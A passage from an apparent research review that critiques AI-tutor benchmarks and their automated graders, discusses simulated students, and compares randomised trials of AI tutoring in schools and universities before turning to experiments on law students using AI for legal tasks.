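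*EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat students from different groups fairly, defines leaking the answer far more strictly. Any hint "specific enough that only one next thought is possible" counts as a leak, and the grader must assume a leak when in doubt. The pointed question would probably fail because it directs the student to undo the addition. Only the vague encouragement would clearly pass, although it is the least useful of the three replies.

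These rubrics disagree about how much help a student should get, and the right amount depends on the student. The pointed question suits someone who has made one slip, but someone who has failed at the same step four times may need to see the full solution and then try another equation. A grader who sees only one mistake and one reply can't tell which kind of student the tutor is helping. Evaluators could test directly whether a tutor adapts by changing the student's history or error and checking whether the reply changes appropriately. Borchers and Shou made one such comparison, cited by Adak and colleagues, and found that the models' teaching changed little in response to students' errors.

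### Current benchmarks and their graders

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 examples from six high-school subjects in science, maths and computing. In each example, the model being tested has to re-explain something after a student's follow-up question, assess a student's work, or give a stuck student a hint. More than half of the examples include an image, such as a photo of handwritten working. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades each reply against 3 to 39 criteria written by experts.

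To check this grader, the researchers had three people rate each criterion on 250 examples. The grader's F1 score against the majority view was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of true cases that a grader finds with the share of its findings that are right. Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, reports an agreement rate of 0.75 among people and 0.78 between people and the automatic grader. The grader therefore agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but many marks are still disputed.

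No model scored above 56% in the original paper. The leaderboard now has Muse Spark first at 68.6% and GPT-5.4 Pro second at 56.6%, but doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Srinivasa and colleagues kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so the scores are useful for comparing models on hard cases but don't show how often a tutor would go wrong in an ordinary lesson. Scale Labs' interpretation of the original top score, that even the strongest model fails nearly half of the essential criteria, is misleading for the same reason.

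*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how tutors respond to students who refuse to work, get upset or stop paying attention. It contains 923 short tutoring dialogues, which language models generated from 300 published case studies. Each dialogue ends with difficult behaviour, and the tutor either writes the next reply or plans several weeks of support. A Gemini model then checks the response against criteria, typically two or three, based on approaches that worked in the original case. The response succeeds if it meets any one of them.

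Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 11 models, succeeding in 55.8% of cases overall. Its success rate was 67% for immediate replies and 43% for long-term plans. Some of the failures may have been good teaching, since a sensible approach gets no credit if the case study didn't document it. The tutor also gets only one sentence of background, whereas a teacher would usually know the child. Twelve students with experience of reading academic papers compared samples of the material with the original studies and gave the rubrics an average of 2.69 out of 3. This is evidence that the rubrics reflect the case studies, but not that the Gemini model applied them correctly. The researchers report consistent results with other models as graders.

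Broad teaching qualities are harder to grade automatically. In the BEA shared task, a 2025 research competition, teams predicted human labels for four of Maurya and colleagues' dimensions, using 2,444 replies from people and models. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the human labellers' agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.65, and that the best automatic graders had F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.72. When Maurya and colleagues tried the language model Prometheus2 as a grader, its marks correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human labels. TutorBench's grader may do better partly because it is easier to check whether a reply "names the sign error" than whether it "gives useful guidance".

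### What students do with the feedback

Students can ignore a tutor's reply even when it satisfies a rubric. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students got feedback from one AI tutor in autumn 2024 and from another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the second was instructed to look for likely misconceptions from a list the teachers had written.

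GPT-4.1 graded the feedback on Maurya and colleagues' eight dimensions. Both tutors got the desired mark at least 88% of the time on every dimension, so the rubric could show little difference between them. The researchers also examined each student's next submission to see which sentences of feedback had influenced it. Depending on the assignment, students used between 64% and 74% of the first tutor's sentences and between 81% and 86% of the second's. Students also applied the second tutor's advice correctly more often on the first two assignments, but not consistently on the later ones. Different students took the course each year, which could explain part of the difference.

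Students can act on feedback without learning from it. When the first tutor revealed an answer, students correctly applied 68% of the feedback they used, compared with 51% when it didn't. The gap was larger for the second tutor. Niousha and colleagues think that students were copying. A school that judged tutors by how successfully students used their feedback could therefore choose one that gives students the answers.

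The researchers also asked students whether the feedback was helpful. They conclude that these ratings were more strongly associated with students' use of the feedback than with the teaching scores. The evidence for this is thin. Both measures of use were statistically significant, while most of the teaching dimensions weren't, but the two sets of measures explained the ratings equally badly. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over guessing the average rating, the model based on teaching scores reached 0.0048 and the one based on use reached 0.0047.

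### Simulated students

Testing with real students is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the student. They might prompt it to act as a ninth-grader who thinks a number keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign. The tutor and the simulated student exchange messages, and another model may grade the conversation. Researchers can return to the same point in the conversation and try a different hint, which they can't do with a real child.

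More elaborate simulations use a real student's past answers or an estimate of their ability. For example, a simulator can set the chance of a correct answer from the student's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If a student's ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 0.4, the student should get about 60% of such questions right. A simulator that matches this rate may be good enough to sort questions from easy to hard. But the formula doesn't predict which wrong answer the student will give or how a hint will change their understanding. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator adequate for ranking difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

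Even the tone of simulated students is often wrong. Teachers who tutored them in a study by Martynova and others found them unrealistically attentive and articulate. *TutorCaseBench* adds that they accept correction without resistance and seldom show frustration. A larger problem would remain even if the tone were realistic, because the underlying model can already solve the exercise. Its confusion may therefore vanish after any hint, which would make every tutor look effective. Scarlatos and others compared simulated students with real ones and found differences in their mistakes, in how they took part in the dialogue and in how they learned.

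Suppose that 30% of real students correct the algebra mistake after vague encouragement and 55% after a pointed question, while simulated students correct it 90% of the time after either (invented figures). The simulated students couldn't show which reply is better, even if they sounded exactly like teenagers. To validate a simulator for comparing tutors, researchers need to know how real students responded to different kinds of help. Using the same family of models as student and grader adds another risk, because the two may share a bias towards teaching that doesn't help people.

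### StudentBench's expert reviews and transcript rules

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors with real students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The company Handshake AI ran and funded the research. The researchers measured learning, had experts review the tutors' lesson plans, and used software to look for teaching behaviours in the conversations.

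For the expert reviews, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans. Each pair responded to the same student's practice test, and the reviewers didn't know which model had written which plan. They compared the plans on eight criteria, five about planning (such as whether the most important topics came first) and three about the practice problems (such as whether the answers were correct). The researchers turned these preferences into a score θ for each AI tutor, so that:

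P(experts prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θ_b))

When experts have a preference between two tutors' plans, a one-point lead means they would choose the higher-scoring tutor's plan about 73% of the time. Anthropic's Opus models did especially well.

Some evidence suggests that the experts noticed real differences in quality. In the maths part, the AI tutors whose practice problems they preferred also had fewer answers disputed by students, with a rank correlation of 0.71. In the verbal part, where disputes were rare, the correlation was 0.32 and could easily be due to chance. Disputes are also an imperfect measure of quality, because students can dispute correct answers.

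The software checked each conversation against six fixed rules about wording and the order of messages. A conversation got a point for each behaviour that appeared, regardless of its quality. The table gives the percentage of conversations that satisfied each rule for the highest- and lowest-scoring AI tutors and for human tutors.

| Rule | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
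| Tutor evaluates or builds on a student's message | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Tutor asks for an explanation | 82 | 50 | 62 |
| At least four tutor messages invite a response | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Tutor asks for an attempt within its first five messages | 85 | 86 | 10 |
| Tutor answers a student with at least 140 words, including part of a solution or calculation | 96 | 49 | 36 |
| Tutor checks reasoning or strategy at least twice | 69 | 9 | 63 |
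| Average | 89 | 66 | 61 |

The expert human tutors scored below every AI tutor, but this reflects the scoring rules more than their teaching. They taught by video call, where few people would speak 140 words of a solution without pausing, and their first five turns may have been greetings. Without the two rules about early attempts and long solutions, their average would be 80, higher than that of every AI tutor except Anthropic's. The rule about long solutions could also reward a tutor for giving away the answer, which loses points on TutorBench.

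### Whether teaching scores predict learning

Northcutt and colleagues state in an appendix that they did not validate the six rules as predictors of learning. In another, they compare the AI tutors' average learning gains with their cost, their speed and the number of messages students sent, but not with the expert or transcript scores. They also found no detectable difference in gains among the 12 AI tutors used in both parts of the exam, so there was little variation for a teaching score to predict.

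In a rough check using the published figures, those 12 tutors' ranks on the six rules had essentially no correlation with their ranks on student gains (about −0.01). Opus 5 came first on the rules and tenth on gains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came ninth on the rules and third on gains. With only 12 tutors and such similar gains, this check could easily miss a moderate relationship, but it gives a school no reason to choose a tutor by its transcript score.

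A convincing study would assign students at random to many different tutors. Graders would score the teaching in each conversation without knowing the students' results, and the students would later take an unassisted test that included new kinds of problem. Researchers would then check whether tutors with higher teaching scores produced larger gains. They would need to compare tutors rather than individual conversations, because a student who explains their thinking well may both draw better replies from the tutor and learn more anyway. The study would therefore need enough tutors as well as enough students. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between teaching scores and gains with 80% probability would take about 29 tutors, and more if the gains were measured imprecisely.

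Researchers could also test one behaviour at a time. They could give half the students a tutor that shows the full solution at once, and the other half the same model instructed to ask a pointed question first. If the second group did better on the later test, that would support penalising early answers in the rubric, at least for students like these.

None of these benchmarks has passed such a test, and Adak and colleagues describe no study in which a rubric score predicted learning gains across tutors. They sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners each supports. Seventy-six had at least some evidence of teaching quality, but only ten measured what people learned, and one of those ten tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. They add that these counts aren't failure rates, since many of the papers aimed only to build a grader or a simulator.

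StudentBench's anonymised data are public, so other researchers could grade its conversations on Maurya and colleagues' eight dimensions and compare the grades with the gains. But because the gains were similar across tutors, a proper test would probably need a wider range of tutors, including some bad ones.

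## Randomised trials of AI tutoring

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about fifty classes to three ways of practising.

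One group had its textbook and notes. Another could use GPT Base, a chat window running on the language model GPT-4 with a short instruction to help with the current problem. The third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with much longer instructions. For each problem, the school's teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed the model to offer hints without giving away the answer.

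On the practice problems, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the textbook group.

The practice score measures what a pupil and a chatbot produce together (an assisted outcome), while the exam score measures what the pupil can do without the AI (an unassisted outcome). A school that compared only practice scores would have ranked the textbook last, even though no group scored higher in the exam than the pupils who used it.

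Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread, to compare results across tests. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the textbook group's scores had an SD of 0.277, so the effect was about −0.2 SD. The effect of GPT Tutor was −0.01 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.1 SD, so it may have slightly helped or harmed pupils.

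GPT-4 was weak at mathematics by today's standards. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no detectable effect on pupils' performance on the matching exam problem. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that many were simply copying.

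If that is right, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve the problem. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the predicted loss in the exam with an error-free chatbot would have been 0.035 instead of about 0.055. Nearly two-thirds of the harm would remain, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero harm.

The pupils misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm from GPT Base and wrongly concluded that GPT Tutor had helped.

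### Being offered a tool and using it

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with free lessons and exercises. Khan Academy produced similar small gains with and without an AI tutor, but students seldom used the tutor. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school makes such a tutor available, but weak evidence of how the tutor affects students who use it.

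Most trials report the effect of the offer. They compare everyone who could use the AI with everyone who couldn't, including those who ignored it, because the students who choose to use a tutor may be keener than the rest. Researchers can estimate the effect of use separately:

effect of use = effect of the offer / (share who use it when offered − share who use it anyway)

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report both figures. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some students could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others could search the web but couldn't use AI. All the students then took a test without help, and nearly all returned about a week later for another test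 and essay, also without help.

The students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. About 70% of them had used it, and almost nobody in the other group had, so the effect of use on the first test was about 0.28/0.70 = 0.40 SD. This assumes access to AI made no difference to students who didn't use it.

Both tests were short, and the gain on each was less than half a question. The gain a week later was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.068). Some students cheated on the first test, and cheating was more common among those who had been allowed AI. Without the students who admitted breaking the rules, the immediate gain falls to 0.15 SD. The researchers found no cheating on the second test, so that result is more trustworthy, though it is less precise.

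The formula can mislead when pupils use a tutor to different degrees. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a setting of Google's chatbot Gemini that helps students work towards an answer. Offering pupils Guided Learning raised their scores by 0.258 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Because 69% of the pupils used Gemini for at least 12 hours, the researchers estimated that reaching 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD.

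That estimate assumes that pupils who used Gemini for less than 12 hours, even for 11, learned nothing from it. The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to only 0.19 SD over 12 hours. The effect of the offer, 0.258 SD, doesn't depend on how they define use, so it is the better figure to quote.

### When teachers run the AI

The Sierra Leone trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, half the classes carried on as usual. In the others, the researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain.

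The new lessons also brought tablets or computers, work in pairs and a fixed lesson structure. The trial doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the chatbot's, and Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' role as essential. Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, which implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically improve by only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year.

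Pupils who started out stronger gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of initial skill, so a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. A school could expect this programme to do very little for pupils who had fallen behind.

Some pupils also missed a test. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,637 pupils took the final test and 1,423 had results from both tests. If the pupils who missed a test differed between the two groups, the estimate could be too high or too low.

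In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues gave teachers far more freedom, letting them design AI tools for their own classes with technical help from the researchers. Some built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mainly in applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes got their tools at once and which waited a term.

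They then compared how exam results changed in the two groups. In an invented example, the average rises from 70 to 75 in classes that get AI at once and from 71 to 73 in classes that wait. The first group improves by 5 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect is 3 points. This method accounts for lasting differences between classes, such as one professor always setting harder exams.

Li and colleagues counted only assessments that students took without AI, mostly supervised paper exams. The gain was 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages and 0.32 SD when they analysed individual students. The class-level estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. They also left out classes whose teacher, curriculum or assessments had changed meaningfully. That makes the exams easier to compare, but it could bias the result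 if getting AI made instructors more likely to redesign their courses.

In a survey of students whose classes had the tools, 16 times as many said AI had improved the course as said it had made it worse. But only 41% of students responded, and the universities' own course evaluations showed no detectable change in satisfaction.

Google also ran a trial in the UK in which human tutors supervised the AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi describe how LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted messages to secondary school pupils. A human tutor checked each draft before sending it, and the tutors approved the vast majority without edits. The researchers compared this arrangement with human tutors working alone and with hints written in advance, and they report good short-term results for pupils.

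The same tutors could work both with and without LearnLM, so they may have picked up ideas from its drafts and used them when working alone. That would make the difference between the two kinds of tutoring look smaller. The approval rate is also incomplete evidence of safety. If tutors corrected one message in fifty, the risk of using LearnLM without them would depend on whether they were fixing clumsy phrases or wrong methods.

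In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues ran a trial in classes taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, even though the tutor was part of the course. This is a larger harm than GPT Base caused in Turkey, and it affected the grades on students' records.

### Testing whether AI equals a human tutor

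Northcutt and colleagues make the boldest claim, that AI is as good as expert human tutors at raising GRE scores. Their analysis of StudentBench covers 2,383 people, most aged 18 to 24. Each took a 27-question practice exam in maths (the Quantitative part) or English (the Verbal part), spent an hour in one of three conditions and then took a second exam. A few people did both parts. Students worked with one of several AI tutors in 2,139 sessions, had a video call with an expert human tutor in 140, and watched videos unrelated to the GRE in 190.

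An ordinary significance test can't establish that two kinds of tutoring are equally good, because a small or noisy trial will often find no significant difference even when there is a large one. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then have to show that the true difference is smaller.

Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at 0.25 SD of the students' gains, or 4.09 percentage points. After adjusting for starting scores, they found that AI tutoring produced gains 0.58 points smaller than human tutoring, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.03. The test requires the whole interval to lie inside the margin:

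−4.09 < −2.18 and 1.03 < 4.09

Both conditions hold, so AI tutoring passed. Whether that justifies the word "equivalent" depends on the margin. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points more than the videos did (between one and two questions out of 27), and human tutoring by 7.04 points more. The margin of 4.09 points is 58% of the human tutors' benefit. In a large enough trial, an AI tutor that provided less than half the human tutors' benefit could have passed.

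The result is better than the margin required. At the bottom of the interval, AI tutoring is 2.18 points behind human tutoring, which is about 31% of the human tutors' benefit. If that benefit is taken to be exactly 7.04 points, the evidence suggests that AI tutoring kept at least two-thirds of it. A school that required 80% would need a margin of 1.41 points, which AI tutoring would not meet.

The combined result also hides a difference between the two parts of the exam.

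| Part of the exam | AI minus human, in points | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Quantitative | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes, in the main analysis |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

The Verbal interval extends beyond the margin, so the trial did not show equivalence on that part. The whole interval is below zero, which is some evidence that the human tutors did better. However, a separate test did not establish that the gap between AI and human tutoring differed between the two parts, so it is premature to conclude that AI can match human tutors at maths but not at English.

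A further weakness is that each part of the exam had only nine human tutors. Students who share a tutor don't provide independent evidence about human tutoring in general, because if that tutor is unusually good, they will all tend to do well. Shared tutors and students who took both parts linked 102 of the 140 human sessions into a single group. The main analysis allows for this, and its result held when the researchers removed each tutor in turn. But in a simpler analysis that grouped students by tutor without adjusting for their starting scores, neither part passed.

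The 6.15-point gain is also hard to attribute to tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that spent the hour doing GRE problems without a tutor, and they acknowledge that the trial can't separate the benefit of an AI tutor from the benefit of practice. In the Quantitative part, students who got ten more practice problems right gained about 5.6 points more. Stronger or keener students may have both solved more problems and improved more, but a book of practice questions might have produced much of the gain.

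The researchers removed 186 sessions in which students barely took part in the AI tutoring. When they put nearly all of them back, the difference from human tutoring changed only slightly, from −0.58 to −0.43 points. Students received $50 for completing a session, so the trial provides little evidence of how many would use such a tutor unpaid.

Northcutt and colleagues emphasise that Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google, matched human tutoring at 1/918 of the cost per point gained. They compared about seven cents of computing with an assumed $75 an hour for a tutor, leaving out the cost of building and running the application. The interval for the difference between Gemma and human tutors, −3.93 to 1.75 points, only just fits inside the equivalence margin, and they tested 12 AI tutors without correcting for the number of tests. They also work for the company that runs the platform, so an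 independent trial with more human tutors would make the claim of equivalence much more convincing.

### Why the results conflict

The table gives the main results. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) unless marked otherwise, and a plus sign means students with AI did better.

| Trial | AI | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | GPT-4 with a plain prompt | Textbook and notes | Exam after practice | −0.2 |
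| The same trial | GPT-4 with hints and teachers' solutions | Textbook and notes | Exam after practice | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes, US college | Any AI tool, mostly ChatGPT | Web search without AI | Test at once; test a week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Northcutt and colleagues, online | AI tutors with simple prompts | Unrelated videos; expert human tutors | GRE-style exam after an hour | +6.15 points; −0.58 points |
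| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Tools designed by instructors | Classes that waited a term | AI-free exams | +0.26 at class level |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Gemini in teacher-led lessons | Ordinary lessons | Maths test at the end of the trial | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Khan Academy without one | Learning gains | Small gains either way |
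| Liu and colleagues, US university | Tutor built into the course | Sections without access | Final grades | −0.37 |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi, UK | Messages checked by human tutors | Human tutors alone; prepared hints | Short-term success in maths | Good short-term results |

Chance could explain some of the spread. The 95% intervals for the gains at the 19 universities and in Sierra Leone both start just above zero and end near 0.5 SD, so either true effect could be half or twice the estimate. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.29. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the harm in Turkey, because the interval for GPT Base there, about −0.35 to −0.04 SD, doesn't overlap with those for the universities or Sierra Leone.

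**Guardrails** have the best evidence because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. Pupils using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher in the exam than those using GPT Base, which was just enough to bring them level with the textbook group. Contractor and Reyes list this trial among six that steered learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. In four, steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In another, a more structured tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the last, learners given written advice pasted in fewer questions, but their exam results did not improve.

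Yet the Middlebury students gained from ordinary ChatGPT with no guardrails. Most users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The 9% who had it do the work for them produced essays 1.50 SD better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were 0.14 SD worse. This fits the idea that copying prevents learning, but the group was only six or seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use the tool.

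Li and colleagues favour **teacher involvement** as the explanation, arguing that earlier studies imposed a uniform tool, whereas their own instructors could build what suited their students. Their trial couldn't test this, because no class received a standard tool for comparison. Other results count against it. GPT Tutor contained detailed material from the school's own teachers and produced no gain over a textbook, while the Middlebury students gained without any teacher. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports another randomised trial in Turkish schools, in which giving teachers an AI tool to help them prepare reduced their students' motivation by 0.11 SD. That trial concerned teachers' use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about tutoring, but it suggests that putting a teacher in charge isn't enough.

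Low use probably explains the weak result in Tennessee, since a tutor can't do much for students who rarely open it. But low use would normally push an effect towards zero, so it can't by itself explain a negative one. More hours of use also don't reliably bring larger gains. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference by length of use, or between ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4.

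**Study time** matters because students often use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and others, in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI did just as well in the exam. The Middlebury trial removed this effect by giving everyone the same time, and its authors warn against concluding that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. Lost study time might explain the lower grades in Liu and colleagues' trial, but it is a poor explanation for the harm in Turkey, where pupils practised in fixed-length class sessions.

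The measured benefit of AI tutoring depends on what it is compared with. StudentBench's AI tutors did much better than unrelated videos and slightly worse than human tutors, but nobody knows how they would have compared with a practice book. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the alternative was an ordinary lesson, so there may have been more room for improvement than at an American university. But Li and colleagues also found gains at universities, so a weak alternative can't fully explain the benefit.

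The outcome measured may matter just as much. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, and a student who has ChatGPT write an essay on carbon capture may still learn some facts from reading it, but a pupil who copies the answer to an equation learns almost nothing about solving the next one. Each exam problem in Turkey also closely resembled a practice problem, so the textbook group had in effect practised the exam without AI.

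AI seems to help students when it explains things and to harm them when it takes over work that they will later have to do alone. This fits the Turkish and Middlebury results fairly well. It also fits how pupils used AI in Sierra Leone, where they mainly sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations and Gemini gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages. It could also fit the lower university grades, but only if those students used their tutor to avoid work.

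Researchers could test the rival explanations together by running several versions of a programme in the same schools. Some classes would get a plain chatbot and others a guarded one. Half of each group would use the chatbot in teacher-led lessons and half on their own. Everyone would take the same unassisted exam a month later. Judging by the precision of the Sierra Leone trial, about 130 classes would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between plain and guarded chatbots.

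### Models, applications and ways of teaching

The Turkish trial shows most clearly that validating a model doesn't validate the applications built on it. Both chatbots used GPT-4, but one harmed exam results and the other, GPT Tutor, had no detectable effect. The trial can't show which part of GPT Tutor made the difference, because the hints, correct solutions and lists of mistakes were tested together.

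StudentBench comes closest to comparing models, because every AI tutor for a given part of the exam had the same prompts. But its claim of equivalence rests on the average across all the AI tutors, which doesn't show that each tutor was equivalent. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra had also come out by the time the results appeared. A school could take the trial as evidence that lightly prompted chatbots can help motivated adults prepare for a test, but it would need separate evidence for its own tutor and pupils.

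The Sierra Leone trial tested a way of using Gemini in lessons run by trained teachers. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. The result applies to lessons run in the same way, so a company couldn't fairly use it to advertise Gemini to a parent whose child studies alone. Google and Fab AI plan similar short trials in several countries, which could show whether the approach works elsewhere.

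Li and colleagues tested an even broader policy of giving instructors support and letting them design their own tools. The instructors came up with 33 types of use, and the trial was too small to tell which ones worked. A university could reasonably adopt the policy on this evidence, but it couldn't claim a gain of 0.26 SD for any one professor's chatbot. The Middlebury trial likewise tested a rule allowing or forbidding AI during a timed assignment, and the Tennessee trial tested the decision to offer a tutor. The UK trial validates LearnLM only together with the people who checked its messages.

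A school that wants to give ninth-graders an algebra chatbot for homework would find no close match among these trials. The Turkish pupils were the right age and studied the right subject, but in supervised lessons with an old model. The Middlebury students used an ordinary chatbot, but they were adults at a selective college writing timed essays. The school would do better to run its own small trial, in which some classes get the chatbot a term later than others and every pupil takes an exam without it.

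## Experiments with people doing legal work with AI

A lawyer who gets an answer from a research tool may accept it, correct it or wrongly reject it. Suppose the tool is right with probability a, and the lawyer rejects a share w of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. Then:

P(final answer is right) = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

With a tool that is right 90% of the time, a careful lawyer who rejects 5% of its right answers and corrects 80% of its wrong ones will be right 93.5% of the time. A lawyer who distrusts the tool, rejecting 20% of its right answers and correcting only half of its wrong ones, will be right 77% of the time and might do better without it. Tests of a tool on its own, like the one by Vals AI, can estimate how often the tool is right, but not how often lawyers will reject its right answers or correct its wrong ones. A law firm also needs to know how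 well its lawyers work without the tool, and how long they take with and without it.

### Law students with GPT-4 and later tools

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran what they call the first randomised trial of AI's effect on human legal analysis. In summer 2023, sixty law students at the University of Minnesota each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, with or without GPT-4. The students had several hours of training in using it. The researchers timed the students and graded their work without knowing who had used AI.

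| Task | Effect of GPT-4 on the grade (4-point scale) | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

Even the largest gain in quality was smaller than the difference between a B+ and an A−. The time savings matter more, since a student who needs 32% less time for each contract can draft about 47% more contracts in the same time. Where GPT-4 improved quality, weaker students gained most. The students also guessed correctly which tasks it had helped with, unlike the Turkish pupils, who hadn't noticed that GPT Base was harming their learning.

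Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools. Vincent AI is a legal research product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview was an OpenAI model that worked through a problem before writing its answer. An early version of the paper covered 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Each student was to do six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, according to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and overall quality was the average of the five scores.

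Both tools raised quality significantly. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%, and the tools did especially well at writing persuasive letters and analyzing complaints. But the researchers defined productivity as quality divided by minutes, which can favor poor work done quickly. A memo that scores 6 after an hour gets 0.1 points a minute, while one that scores 3 after 20 minutes gets 0.15. The second counts as 50% more productive, though a supervising partner would probably send it back. Quality rose in this trial, so careless speed can't fully explain the gains, but a firm should look at quality and time separately. The students also reported their own times.

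Like Vals AI's overall scores, an average over five criteria can hide a serious fault such as an invented citation. A memo that scores 1 for accuracy and 6 on the other four criteria still averages 5.0. Schwarcz and colleagues did look at hallucinations, and report that Vincent AI did not add to them. They also report that o1-preview deepened the analysis, and suggest that a tool combining retrieval with reasoning could do better than either.

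The researchers registered the trial about six weeks after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose these measures before seeing the results. The tools date from 2024, so the size of the gains is probably out of date. The trial still shows that GPT-4's small effect on quality was specific to one model and four tasks, and that it was too early to conclude that AI only makes legal work faster.

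### Taking the AI away

A good memo is less useful if the associate who wrote it can't answer a judge's questions about it. In April 2026 Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. The students did four tasks on a subject unfamiliar to them, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. The researchers predicted that students who used AI for the first task would do worse once they had to work without it.

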